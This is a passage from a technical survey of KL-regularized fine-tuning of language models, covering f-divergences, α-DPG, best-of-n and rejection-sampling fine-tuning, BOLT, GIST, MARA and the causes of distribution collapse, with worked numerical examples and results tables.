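$$\nabla D_f(\pi\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

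Changing the divergence therefore changes only the weight on each sample. The table gives the weights in terms of $w=p(y)/\pi(y)$, omitting constants that do not affect the average gradient. A response that the target never produces has $w=0$, and one that the policy produces much less often than the target does has a large $w$.

| Divergence | Weight | At $w=0$ | At $w=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
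| Forward KL | $w-1$ | −1 | 999 |
| Reverse KL | $\log w$ | $-\infty$ | 6.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{1+w}{2}$ | −0.69 | 6.2 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if $w>1$, −0.5 if $w<1$ | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the policy class contains the target and training finds the minimum, the choice of divergence makes no difference, because each of these divergences is zero only at the target. The choice can matter a great deal when the class lacks the target. In Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences, the reference policy was correct 35% of the time. Among policies that condition only on the previous token, the one with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model (1.0 nats) keeps the variety of outputs but is correct only 39% of the time. Training with a weak KL penalty gave a policy that was almost always correct but lost nearly all the variety, with a forward KL of 6.3 nats.

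Go and colleagues found that the choice of divergence also affects whether training gets close to the target. They first trained GPT-2 small towards a Gibbs target for positive sentiment at $\beta=0.1$. Minimizing the reverse KL, which is the KL-penalized objective, gave the lowest reverse KL and the most positive texts, but the texts had low entropy and the other three divergences did not fall. Minimizing any of those three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

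They then required the generated text to contain particular words, the rarest of which GPT-2 uses in fewer than one text in 100,000. The forward-KL method did worst, even when they measured the result in forward KL. They suspect the high variance of its weights was the cause. Larger batches reduced the variance but did not close the gap. The total variation method had trouble when the policy was already near the target, because its weights stay at plus or minus 0.5 no matter how small the remaining error is.

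Go and colleagues separated the effects of the policy class from those of the optimizer by using a pretrained model with the same architecture as the target, which guarantees that the policy class contains the target. The forward-KL method still lagged. The reverse-KL method lost entropy early but then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This fits the theory, since the reverse KL reaches its minimum at the target when the class contains it. It also shows that entropy lost during training can be regained. In the sentiment task, the differences between divergences persisted in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

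Go and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon as a default because its weights stay moderate in both directions. But its gradient on lost responses is weaker than the forward KL's. For the response with a probability of one in a million, the exact forward-KL gradient has a strength of 0.179. The Jensen–Shannon weight is only 11.4, which, multiplied by the probability, gives a strength of about 0.00001, roughly the same as with the reverse KL. The large weights that make the forward KL noisy would also allow it to recover lost responses.

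### Alpha-DPG and the filtered model

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) target the filtered model. They cannot use the reverse KL because it is infinite for this target, so they use α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at $\alpha=0$ towards the reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. (*APO* (2025), a related method, runs the scale in the opposite direction.) Their method, α-DPG, weights each sample by $w^{1-\alpha}-1$, capped at 10. They report that training is unstable without this cap when $\alpha$ is 0.5 or less.

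If $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $\pi^+$ is the policy conditioned on being correct, they prove that

$$D_\alpha(\pi,p)=\frac{1-a^\alpha}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+a^\alpha D_\alpha(\pi^+,p)$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes distorted proportions among correct ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays finite, so the method increasingly resembles plain reward maximization. At $\alpha=0.999$, for example, a wrong answer has a weight of −1, while a correct answer that is a thousand times too rare has a weight of only 0.007.

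Kruszewski and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They used about 10,000 problems, drew four proofs per problem at each step, and trained for 200 steps. On 200 held-out problems they measured *pass@1*, the chance that a single proof is correct, and *pass@256*, the chance that at least one of 256 is. They measured diversity as the entropy of the lemmas and theorems that the proofs cite.

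| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Entropy of cited results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0$ | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.995$ | 72.0 | 82.5 | 2.59 |

Raising $\alpha$ increases precision but reduces coverage, and most of the α-DPG models lie on or near the best available trade-off. The model with $\alpha=0.25$ leads GRPO without a penalty by 15 of the 200 problems (7.5 percentage points), but it leads the base model by only four (2 points).

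None of these models behaves like the filtered model on the test problems. The filtered model would solve every problem that the base model can solve at all on its first attempt, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. The highest pass@1 in the study was 72.2%, at $\alpha=0.997$. Some of this shortfall may occur because the models generalize imperfectly to new problems.

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, not the target. Their GRPO run with $\beta=0.1$ fits this explanation poorly. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, that run's optimum under either common form of the KL penalty would have above 90% accuracy and keep the base model's proportions among correct proofs. This optimum is close to α-DPG's target. The run ended within about one point of the $\alpha=0$ run on both accuracy and coverage, and it lost no coverage. The GRPO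 run that did lose coverage had no KL penalty, so its objective did not favour the filtered model over any other distribution on correct proofs. The comparison is not decisive, because both high-coverage runs improved accuracy only modestly, and a policy that stays near the base model keeps its coverage under almost any objective.

The four-sample groups also limit how much α-DPG can learn about proportions. It estimates $Z$ for each problem from the same four proofs, so if only one is correct, that proof's estimated $w$ is normally 4, whether the policy produces it too often or too rarely. But estimating $Z$ in advance from 128 samples of the base model gave no clear improvement, so errors in $Z$ are probably not the main obstacle.

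Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could separate the effects of the policy class and the training path. It would start training with a low $\alpha$ and raise it gradually. If the final model were more diverse than one trained at the high value throughout, the path would be at least partly responsible for the lost diversity. If the two models were equally diverse, the loss of diversity would more likely come from which policy in the class the high-$\alpha$ objective favours.

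## Best-of-n sampling and rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The methods so far all change the model's weights. Rejection sampling leaves the weights alone and discards some of the model's responses, so that the remaining ones are exact samples from the Gibbs target. It can be very slow, so developers usually draw a fixed number of responses and keep the best one (best-of-n sampling), or fine-tune the model on the responses they keep (rejection-sampling fine-tuning). Both shortcuts produce a distribution that differs from the Gibbs target.

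### Exact rejection sampling

The accept-or-redraw procedure from the Bayesian reading samples exactly from the optimum. It accepts a response $y$ with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, it accepts 38% of draws, so each sample takes 2.6 draws on average.

The average number of draws per response equals the largest ratio between a response's target and reference probabilities. This is at least the exponential of the target's KL divergence from the reference, so a target 10 nats away takes at least 22,000 draws per response on average. Suppose correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, and the reference policy is correct once in a thousand tries. Each sample then takes an average of 2.7 draws at $\beta=1$, 129 at $\beta=0.2$ and 957 at $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, the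 average approaches 1,000, because the procedure approaches drawing until a response is correct.

We don't know $r_{\max}$ for a learned reward. If we guess too low, some responses have a computed acceptance probability above 1, so we always accept them. This has the same effect as capping the reward at the guess, which changes the Gibbs target just as capping does in PPO.

### Best-of-n as a Gibbs target for another reward

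Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no $r_{\max}$, and its cost is fixed in advance. Suppose rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, and let $u(y)$ be a response's percentile rank, the probability that a random reference response scores no higher. The best of $n$ responses has a rank of at most $u$ with probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives

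$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,n\,u(y)^{n-1}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\log u(y)}}{1/n}$$

This is the Gibbs formula with $\log u(y)$ as the reward, $\beta=1/(n-1)$ and $Z=1/n$. Averaging the log ratio gives a KL divergence from the reference of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats at $n=16$ and only 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) similarly describes best-of-n as essentially the policy that reinforcement learning from human feedback would learn for a monotone transformation of the reward.

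Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so doubling every reward leaves its distribution unchanged but changes the Gibbs target for the raw reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for continuous rewards the two distributions coincide exactly when the reward has a maximum and the amount by which a random reference response falls short of it is exponentially distributed. The log percentile rank is then linear in the reward.

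### Distance from the optimum for the raw reward

For other reward distributions the match is approximate. Suppose rewards under the reference follow a standard normal distribution. The best of 16 responses then has an average reward of 1.77. The Gibbs target with the same average reward has $\beta=0.57$ and is 1.56 nats from the reference, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The difference, 0.28 nats, is the reverse KL from best-of-16 to that target, and any other $\beta$ gives a larger reverse KL. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate formula for the matching $\beta$ under strong assumptions, which gives 0.62 here.

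Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as responses get longer, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the best policy at the same KL allowance falls to zero. They assume that the model draws each token independently, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that $n$ grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

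The theorem has little bearing on the values of $n$ that people use, because for 500 tokens and an allowance of 0.1 nats per token, $n$ would be about $5\times10^{21}$. The divergence per token can also approach zero while the total divergence grows. In the normal example, the total rises from 0.28 nats at $n=16$ to 0.66 nats at $n=1{,}000$.

Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests with randomly generated distributions and $n$ up to 1,000. Best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the optimum when there were more than 1,000 possible outcomes, and within 0.5 nats when there were fewer than ten. The tests may have been unusually favourable because the reward was the logarithm of a random probability. The logarithm of a uniform random number has exactly the exponential shape for which best-of-n and the Gibbs target coincide.

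Best-of-n is much closer to optimal when we measure success by *win rate*, the chance of beating a random response from the reference policy. Gui and colleagues conclude that it offers the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. For continuous rewards, its win rate is very nearly optimal. Best-of-16 wins 94.12% of the time, compared with 94.13% for the best policy with the same KL divergence.

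### Ties and small sets of responses

When responses are discrete, the percentile rank rises in jumps. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if every response has a different reward, best-of-n gives a response the probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

where $F(y)$ is the reference policy's probability of a reward no higher than $r(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ is its probability of a lower one. In the three-response example, best-of-3 is (0.125, 0.387, 0.488). Its optimality gap at $\beta=1$ is 0.025, the smallest for any $n$. Exact rejection has no gap and takes slightly fewer draws on average, but it requires knowing $r_{\max}$.

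Beirami and colleagues also prove that $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which many papers had used as the KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. If there are only two possible responses and they are equally likely, the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when $n$ samples are unlikely to contain the same response twice, as is usual for long texts. It can be far off for a question with a short factual answer.

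Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n has almost the optimal trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, even though its distribution can be very different from the optimal policy's. Their example has three responses with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. At $n=4$, best-of-n gives these responses probabilities of 0.008, 0.648 and 0.344. The optimal policy with the same win rate, 72%, gives them probabilities of 0.045, 0.564 and 0.391. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.445 nats for best-of-n and 0.413 nats for the optimal policy, but the worst response is more than five times as likely under the optimal policy.

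With right-or-wrong rewards, most comparisons are ties. If ties are broken at random, best-of-n keeps the reference's proportions among correct responses and among wrong ones, so for each prompt it is exactly a Gibbs target for the raw reward, with a $\beta$ that depends on the prompt. At $n=16$, $\beta$ is 0.09 if the reference is correct 50% of the time, 0.27 if 10%, and 0.35 if 1%. Best-of-n therefore applies a weaker penalty to easy prompts than to hard ones, and no penalized objective with a single $\beta$ would give the same policy.

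Beirami and colleagues analyse a variant of best-of-n that draws responses until one reaches a reward threshold. For continuous rewards and the same KL divergence as best-of-16, it wins only 92.0% of the time but needs 6.3 draws on average instead of 16. At an average of 16 draws, it wins 96.9% of the time. It therefore wins more often than best-of-16 for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same KL divergence.

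Soft best-of-n draws $n$ responses and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the forward KL from the Gibbs target to the resulting distribution is at most $\log(1+v/n)$, where $v$ is the variance of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference divided by its squared mean. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, $v$ is 0.75, so 16 draws guarantee a divergence below 0.05 nats. But for rewards between 0 and 1 at $\beta=0.1$, $v$ can be as large as 5,500, and the guarantee then requires many thousands of draws.

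### Fine-tuning on the survivors

Drawing many responses for every request takes a lot of compute, so developers often train the model to produce the selected responses directly. In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers and trains on the solutions that reached the right answer. RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) selects responses by a learned reward instead. RAFT++, a 2025 variant for reasoning, adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. *Expert iteration* is a general name for alternating between selection and imitation.

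*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for finding the target distribution of such training. If the samples come from a distribution $q$ and the loss gives each sample $y$ a weight $w(y)$, maximum likelihood minimizes the forward KL from the distribution proportional to $q(y)w(y)$. Keeping only correct samples from the reference gives correct samples a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so the target is the filtered model, whatever $\beta$ the developer intended. The table applies the rule to the three-response example and lists the optimality gap at $\beta=1$.

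| Training data from the reference policy | Distribution that an exact fit reaches | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All samples, equal weights | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.327 |
| Samples with a reward of at least 1 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.320 |
| All samples, weighted by reward | 0, 0.429, 0.571 | 0.209 |
| Best of every three samples | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 | 0.025 |
| All samples, weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$ | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0 |

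Filtering barely improves on the untrained reference here, because removing the worst response raises the KL penalty almost as much as it raises the reward. Filtering comes much closer to the optimum when $\beta$ is small and responses are scored only as right or wrong. Shu and colleagues give an example with one correct and one wrong response, equally likely under the reference. The filtered model falls short of the optimum by 0.313 at $\beta=1$, but by only 0.000005 at $\beta=0.1$.

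### What repeated rounds do

If each round samples from the latest model and fits the selected responses exactly, the effect of further rounds depends on the selection rule. Filtering by correctness reaches the filtered model in one round, and later rounds change nothing. Best-of-n selection gets stronger with each round. The best of four responses that are each the best of four is the best of 16, so $T$ rounds are equivalent to one round with $n^T$ samples. The equivalent $\beta$ for the log-rank reward therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, whereas $T$ rounds of exponential weighting divide $\beta$ by $T$.

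With finite samples, training can lose a correct answer even when the selection rule treats all correct answers equally. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers and the model already gives them the filtered model's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2. In each round, the model writes eight responses, all correct, and is trained to match their frequencies exactly. There is a 17% chance that the rarer answer doesn't appear in the first round. If it doesn't, its probability falls to zero and stays there, because the model can no longer produce it.

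Averaged over many runs, the probabilities remain 0.8 and 0.2, but every run eventually settles on a single answer. With eight responses per round, the chance that two responses from the same model differ shrinks by an eighth each round, from 32% at the start to 8% after ten rounds. With 128 responses per round, it would still be 30% by then. Population geneticists call this process drift. Unlike the softmax effect, it doesn't favour the likelier answer on average. Real networks lose answers more slowly because they don't fit eight samples exactly and they share weights across prompts.

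Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, warn that expert iteration can collapse, and they add a second term to its loss, $c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. An exact fit is then a mixture of the survivors and the reference model, with weights in the ratio 1 to $c$. With $c=0.1$, an answer that had a probability of 0.1 in the reference model can't fall below 0.009, even if it is missing from the survivors, so later rounds can find it again. If the filter keeps only correct responses, repeated exact fits converge to a policy that preserves the reference's proportions among correct responses and among wrong ones, so it is a Gibbs target. If the reference is right half the time and $c=0.1$, this policy is right 95.5% of the time, which corresponds to $\beta=0.33$.

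This result does not hold for the setup of Mukobi and colleagues, who used a learned reward and kept the best of 16 responses. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters and found their method much easier to run than PPO. In sweeps over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and none of theirs did. The reward rose in 85% of their runs, compared with 15% of the PPO runs.

### Selecting or weighting towards a Gibbs target

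In 2023, Tianqi Liu and colleagues proposed statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), which uses rejection sampling to choose responses for preference training. They draw candidates from a supervised model and accept them with the exponential rule, using the highest reward among the candidates in place of $r_{\max}$. A reward model then labels pairs of accepted responses, and a loss like DPO's fits the policy to the pairs. DPO has the same optimum for any data with full coverage, so better-chosen pairs can help only when coverage is incomplete or the policy class lacks the target. When $\beta$ is very small, the substitute for $r_{\max}$ makes the first accepted response almost always the candidate with the highest reward, as in best-of-n.

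Best-of-n distillation trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi et al., 2025) minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and reverse KL, to balance covering the whole distribution against concentrating on its most likely responses. The forward term needs best-of-n samples, which can be generated directly. The reverse term is equivalent to KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the log percentile rank as the reward, so training needs an estimate of each response's rank. If the policy class contains the best-of-n distribution, it minimizes both terms. An adjusted-reward test should therefore use the log rank, because a perfectly trained model would usually fail a test based on the raw reward.

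Zhang and Zhang prove that, given good coverage, the expected reward of a GGPO-trained policy is at least that of best-of-n from the sampling policy, minus terms for the training loss, the penalty and the finite data. This is weaker than matching a particular distribution, because many different distributions would satisfy the bound.

### BOLT

BOLT, the method Shu and colleagues propose, applies the last row of the table to language models. It draws a fixed set of responses from the reference model, weights each by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is estimated from the responses to the same prompt, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. It minimizes the same forward KL as distributional policy gradients, but samples all its data from the reference model before training starts.

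Qwen3-8B was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH problems. Refit, another method in the comparison, weights each response by its raw reward.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.7 | 55.8 | none |
| Refit | 89.2 | 58.4 | 7.0 and 14.3 |
| GRPO | 90.0 | 61.4 | 45.4 and 55.7 |
| BOLT | 90.7 | 62.0 | 6.8 and 13.8 |

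BOLT trains faster mainly because it generates and scores its responses beforehand. Shu and colleagues attribute its lead over Refit to the corrected target. But with right-or-wrong rewards, Refit's target is the filtered model, which is almost the same as the Gibbs target when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, BOLT gives a wrong answer only 0.005% of the weight of a correct answer to the same problem. BOLT also gives hard problems more weight than Refit does. With eight responses per problem, a lone correct answer gets a weight of nearly 8 in BOLT, while each of eight correct answers gets 1. These experiments don't show whether the lead comes from the corrected target or the weighting of problems, and each figure comes from a single run.

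A fixed dataset also limits how close the policy can get to the target. Shu and colleagues prove that a policy confined to a stored set of responses has a gap of at least $-\beta\log m$, where $m$ is the target's probability of that set. If the data for the three-response example lack the third response, the gap is at least 0.753 at $\beta=1$, more than twice the untrained reference's gap. A neural network can produce responses outside its training data, but more passes over the data give it no information about them.

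Even when the data contain correct responses, there may be too few to estimate proportions. If the reference is correct 1% of the time and the target 90%, eight samples from the reference are statistically worth at most a tenth of a sample from the target.

Shu and colleagues therefore also tested sampling again from the improved model. This raised the best accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7% to 91.7%. For Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval, a programming test, accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.1%, compared with 90.8% for GRPO. They prove that if each round reaches its optimum exactly, sampling again from the improved model is more likely to find a correct response than drawing the same total number of samples from the original model. If the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, 32 draws from it have a 28% chance of finding a solution. Four rounds of eight draws at $\beta=1$ would raise this to 90%.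 But the calculation assumes that every round improves the model on this problem, and 92% of the time the first eight draws contain no solution to learn from. Any improvement would then have to come from training on other problems.

### Choosing responses and tokens

Huang and colleagues ask which parts of such a dataset are worth training on. In the Gibbs target, a token's probability is at most $1/p$ times its reference probability $p$, so a token with a reference probability of 0.9 can gain only 11%. The large differences between target and reference in a correct response must therefore be in the unlikely tokens.

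The GIST method draws 16 responses per problem at the normal sampling temperature and 16 at a low temperature, which favours the model's most likely tokens. It keeps four correct responses from the first group and four wrong ones from the second. Training then uses only the tokens with below-average probability in the correct responses and those with above-average probability in the wrong ones.

With BOLT's weights at $\beta=0.1$, GIST raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K to 45.8%, compared with 43.8% from training on all the candidates for the same problems and 43.1% from training on a random choice of four correct and four wrong responses. GIST used a third as many tokens as training on all candidates. Across three small models, GIST's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and a programming test was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points higher than that of BOLT without selection.

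Huang and colleagues derive GIST from the Gibbs target, but the selection changes the distribution that training fits. Suppose at some point in a solution the reference model writes one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and both lead to correct answers equally often. The Gibbs target keeps these proportions. If the average token probability in these solutions is about 0.8, GIST trains on this position only when the rarer word appears, so a model that fit the training distribution exactly would write the rarer word every time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection and masking make the loss an approximation to the forward KL.

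They also combined GIST with plain fine-tuning, which gives the four wrong responses the same weight as the four correct ones, so the loss is far from a fit to the Gibbs target at $\beta=0.1$. Yet in 14 of 15 comparisons the resulting model was at least as accurate as BOLT trained on all candidates. Gains of a few points in accuracy are therefore poor evidence that a policy has moved closer to the Gibbs target.

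## Distribution collapse in problems small enough to solve exactly

A trained policy can concentrate its probability on a few responses for four reasons. With no KL penalty, the objective does not reward variety. With a penalty, the optimum may itself be concentrated. The policy class may not contain the optimum, so training settles on a narrower policy. Or training may stop short of an optimum that the model could represent. These causes are hard to tell apart in a language model because it has too many possible responses to list. With only five or 27 possible responses, we can compute the optimum, the best policies in the class and the policy that training reached, and see which causes apply.

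### No penalty and no preference among correct answers

Dymetman gives an example with five responses that have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the reference policy. The first three are correct, so the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). Without a penalty, its score is 1, the maximum. A policy that always gives the first response also scores 1, although that is the least probable correct response under the reference policy.

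Any KL penalty breaks the tie between the filtered model and the one-response policy in the filtered model's favor, because the filtered model is 0.693 nats from the reference and the one-response policy is 2.303 nats away. They score 0.931 and 0.770 at $\beta=0.1$, and 0.9993 and 0.9977 at $\beta=0.001$. The filtered model's lead is $1.609\,\beta$, which soon becomes too small to notice as $\beta$ shrinks. If a model is right 90% of the time, the average reward of 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.009, about six times the lead at $\beta=0.001$.

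The target itself changes very little as the penalty weakens. If the reference policy's accuracy is $\alpha_0$, the total variation distance between the Gibbs target and the filtered model is the target's probability of a wrong answer, and the forward KL is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{filtered}\,\|\,\pi^*)=\log\left(1+\frac{1-\alpha_0}{\alpha_0}\,e^{-1/\beta}\right)$$

The total variation distance and the forward KL both go to zero as $\beta$ does. Dymetman credits the total variation limit to Kruszewski and colleagues and adds the one for the forward KL. In the five-response example, the distance is already below 0.0001 at $\beta=0.1$. The targets therefore converge to one particular varied distribution as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta=0$, however, any distribution over correct answers maximizes the objective, so the result depends on the training procedure, whose softmax favors likelier answers.

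### When the target itself is concentrated

A KL penalty guarantees a unique optimal policy, but that policy's responses may not be varied. GX-Chen and colleagues examine the policy that fully successful training would produce. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$ the optimal policy makes the better one $e^{100}$ times as likely, a factor of more than $10^{43}$. A learned reward model will often score two equally good answers at least that far apart, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy nearly always gives one of them.

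When the reference policy prefers one response and the reward prefers another, $\beta$ decides between them. The log-odds equation gives the value at which they are equally likely:

$$\beta=\frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, two groups of neighbouring responses have high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and log reference probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. By the formula, responses from the two groups are equally likely at $\beta=0.25/1.90=0.132$. A response from the higher-reward group is 0.8 times as likely as one from the other group at $\beta=0.15$, 1.8 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$, and about ten billion times as likely at $\beta=0.01$. They tested this by training a policy with one parameter for each of 100 tokens, and the more likely group did change between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. Such a policy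 can represent every target distribution, so the objective itself makes the lower-reward group disappear at small $\beta$, and better optimization would only make the disappearance more complete.

Two correct answers with equal rewards, by contrast, keep their reference odds at every $\beta$, so weakening the penalty never makes the rarer one more likely relative to the other. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse too, because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the objective causes collapse whatever algorithm optimizes it. With equal rewards, though, the concentration comes from the reference policy, and the target is exactly as varied among correct answers as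 the reference was. So if training with right-or-wrong rewards makes a model less varied among correct answers, the target can't be the explanation.

Their own test with a language model illustrates the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. At several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model already preferred. But because both numbers earn the same reward, the target keeps the base model's odds between them in every run. Runs that settled on different numbers therefore can't all have reached the target, and a run that stopped producing 2 reached it only if the base model almost never produced 2. So at least part of this collapse happened in training.

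### Changing the reward to flatten the target

A developer who wants a flatter target can change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues show that adding an entropy bonus of strength $\eta$ to the penalized objective gives the optimum

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

If the reference prefers one correct answer to another by 4:1, a bonus with $\eta=\beta$ reduces the target odds to 2:1.

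Their proposed method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), removes the preference entirely among good responses. It takes a threshold $\tau$ and picks an anchor $z$, the response with the highest reference probability among those in the batch that reach the threshold. Every response with $r(y)\ge\tau$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

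and the others keep theirs. In the Gibbs formula the extra term cancels the reference probability, so all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. Take two correct answers with reference probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, a wrong one with 0.5, and $\beta=0.1$. MARA raises the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.139, and the target changes from (0.8, 0.2, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), to within 0.0001.

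The method also erases differences in quality above the threshold. In the three-response example from the start of the report, with $\tau=1$ and $\beta=1$, it lowers the best response's reward from 2 to 1.405. The new optimum is (0.235, 0.383, 0.383), and the expected original reward falls from 1.350 to 1.148.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often and were correct as often as the ordinary runs. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward. On a test set, a second reward model scored the answers at 1.28 after ordinary training, 1.45 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, and 1.60 with MARA and a forward-KL penalty. The number of distinct answers per prompt was 3.88, 4.14 and 4.62, respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, so only the last gain is larger than the noise, and only slightly. Every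 trained model, including both MARA versions, scored below the base model on a measure of diversity in meaning. In drug discovery, an established algorithm found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules with MARA than without it at one reward threshold, and 11% to 12% more at a stricter one. Broader structural diversity was roughly unchanged.

These gains can't come from reaching MARA's optimum, because on long texts that optimum would be useless. If a checker looks only at the final answer, the optimum gives every string that ends correctly the same probability, and nearly all such strings are gibberish followed by the right answer. MARA can help in practice because a model never samples those strings, and the altered reward pushes the probabilities of the responses it does sample towards equality. GX-Chen and colleagues present the experiments as a test of whether training that stops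 early still benefits from a more diverse optimum.

### Targets that no efficient language model represents

A model that writes one token at a time may be unable to reach a target that is easy to define. The target's next-token probability depends on $Z(s)$, a sum over all continuations, and a language model can do only a limited amount of computation to produce that probability.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, using the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. Checking an assignment is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. The paper defines a distribution over texts that each contain a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. Scoring a complete text is efficient. But the probability that the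 assignment starts with "true" is above zero only if the formula has a solution that starts with "true", so a model with the correct next-token probabilities would solve the satisfiability problem.

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs. P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of a stored string of polynomial length, which can differ by input length. The stored string corresponds to trained weights, so the theorem holds for any amount of data and training. Under the assumption, no model whose size and running time grow polynomially with text length can match the distribution. Such a model can't even give zero probability to exactly the texts that should have it, or estimate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor.

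*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adapts the argument to the filtered model. The reference policy generates a problem and a candidate solution, and a checker accepts only valid solutions. If P ≠ NP, then for some efficient reference policies and checkers, no efficient language model matches the filtered model exactly. This assumption is weaker than the one Lin and colleagues make, and the result covers a single fixed program rather than weights that may grow with length.

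Neither assumption has been refuted. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which its AI had produced and the proof checker Lean had verified. The hypothesis said that solving satisfiability with three variables per clause takes exponential time. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, refuting it does not make P equal to NP. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial, and the theorems need only the latter to be true. The refutation also has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

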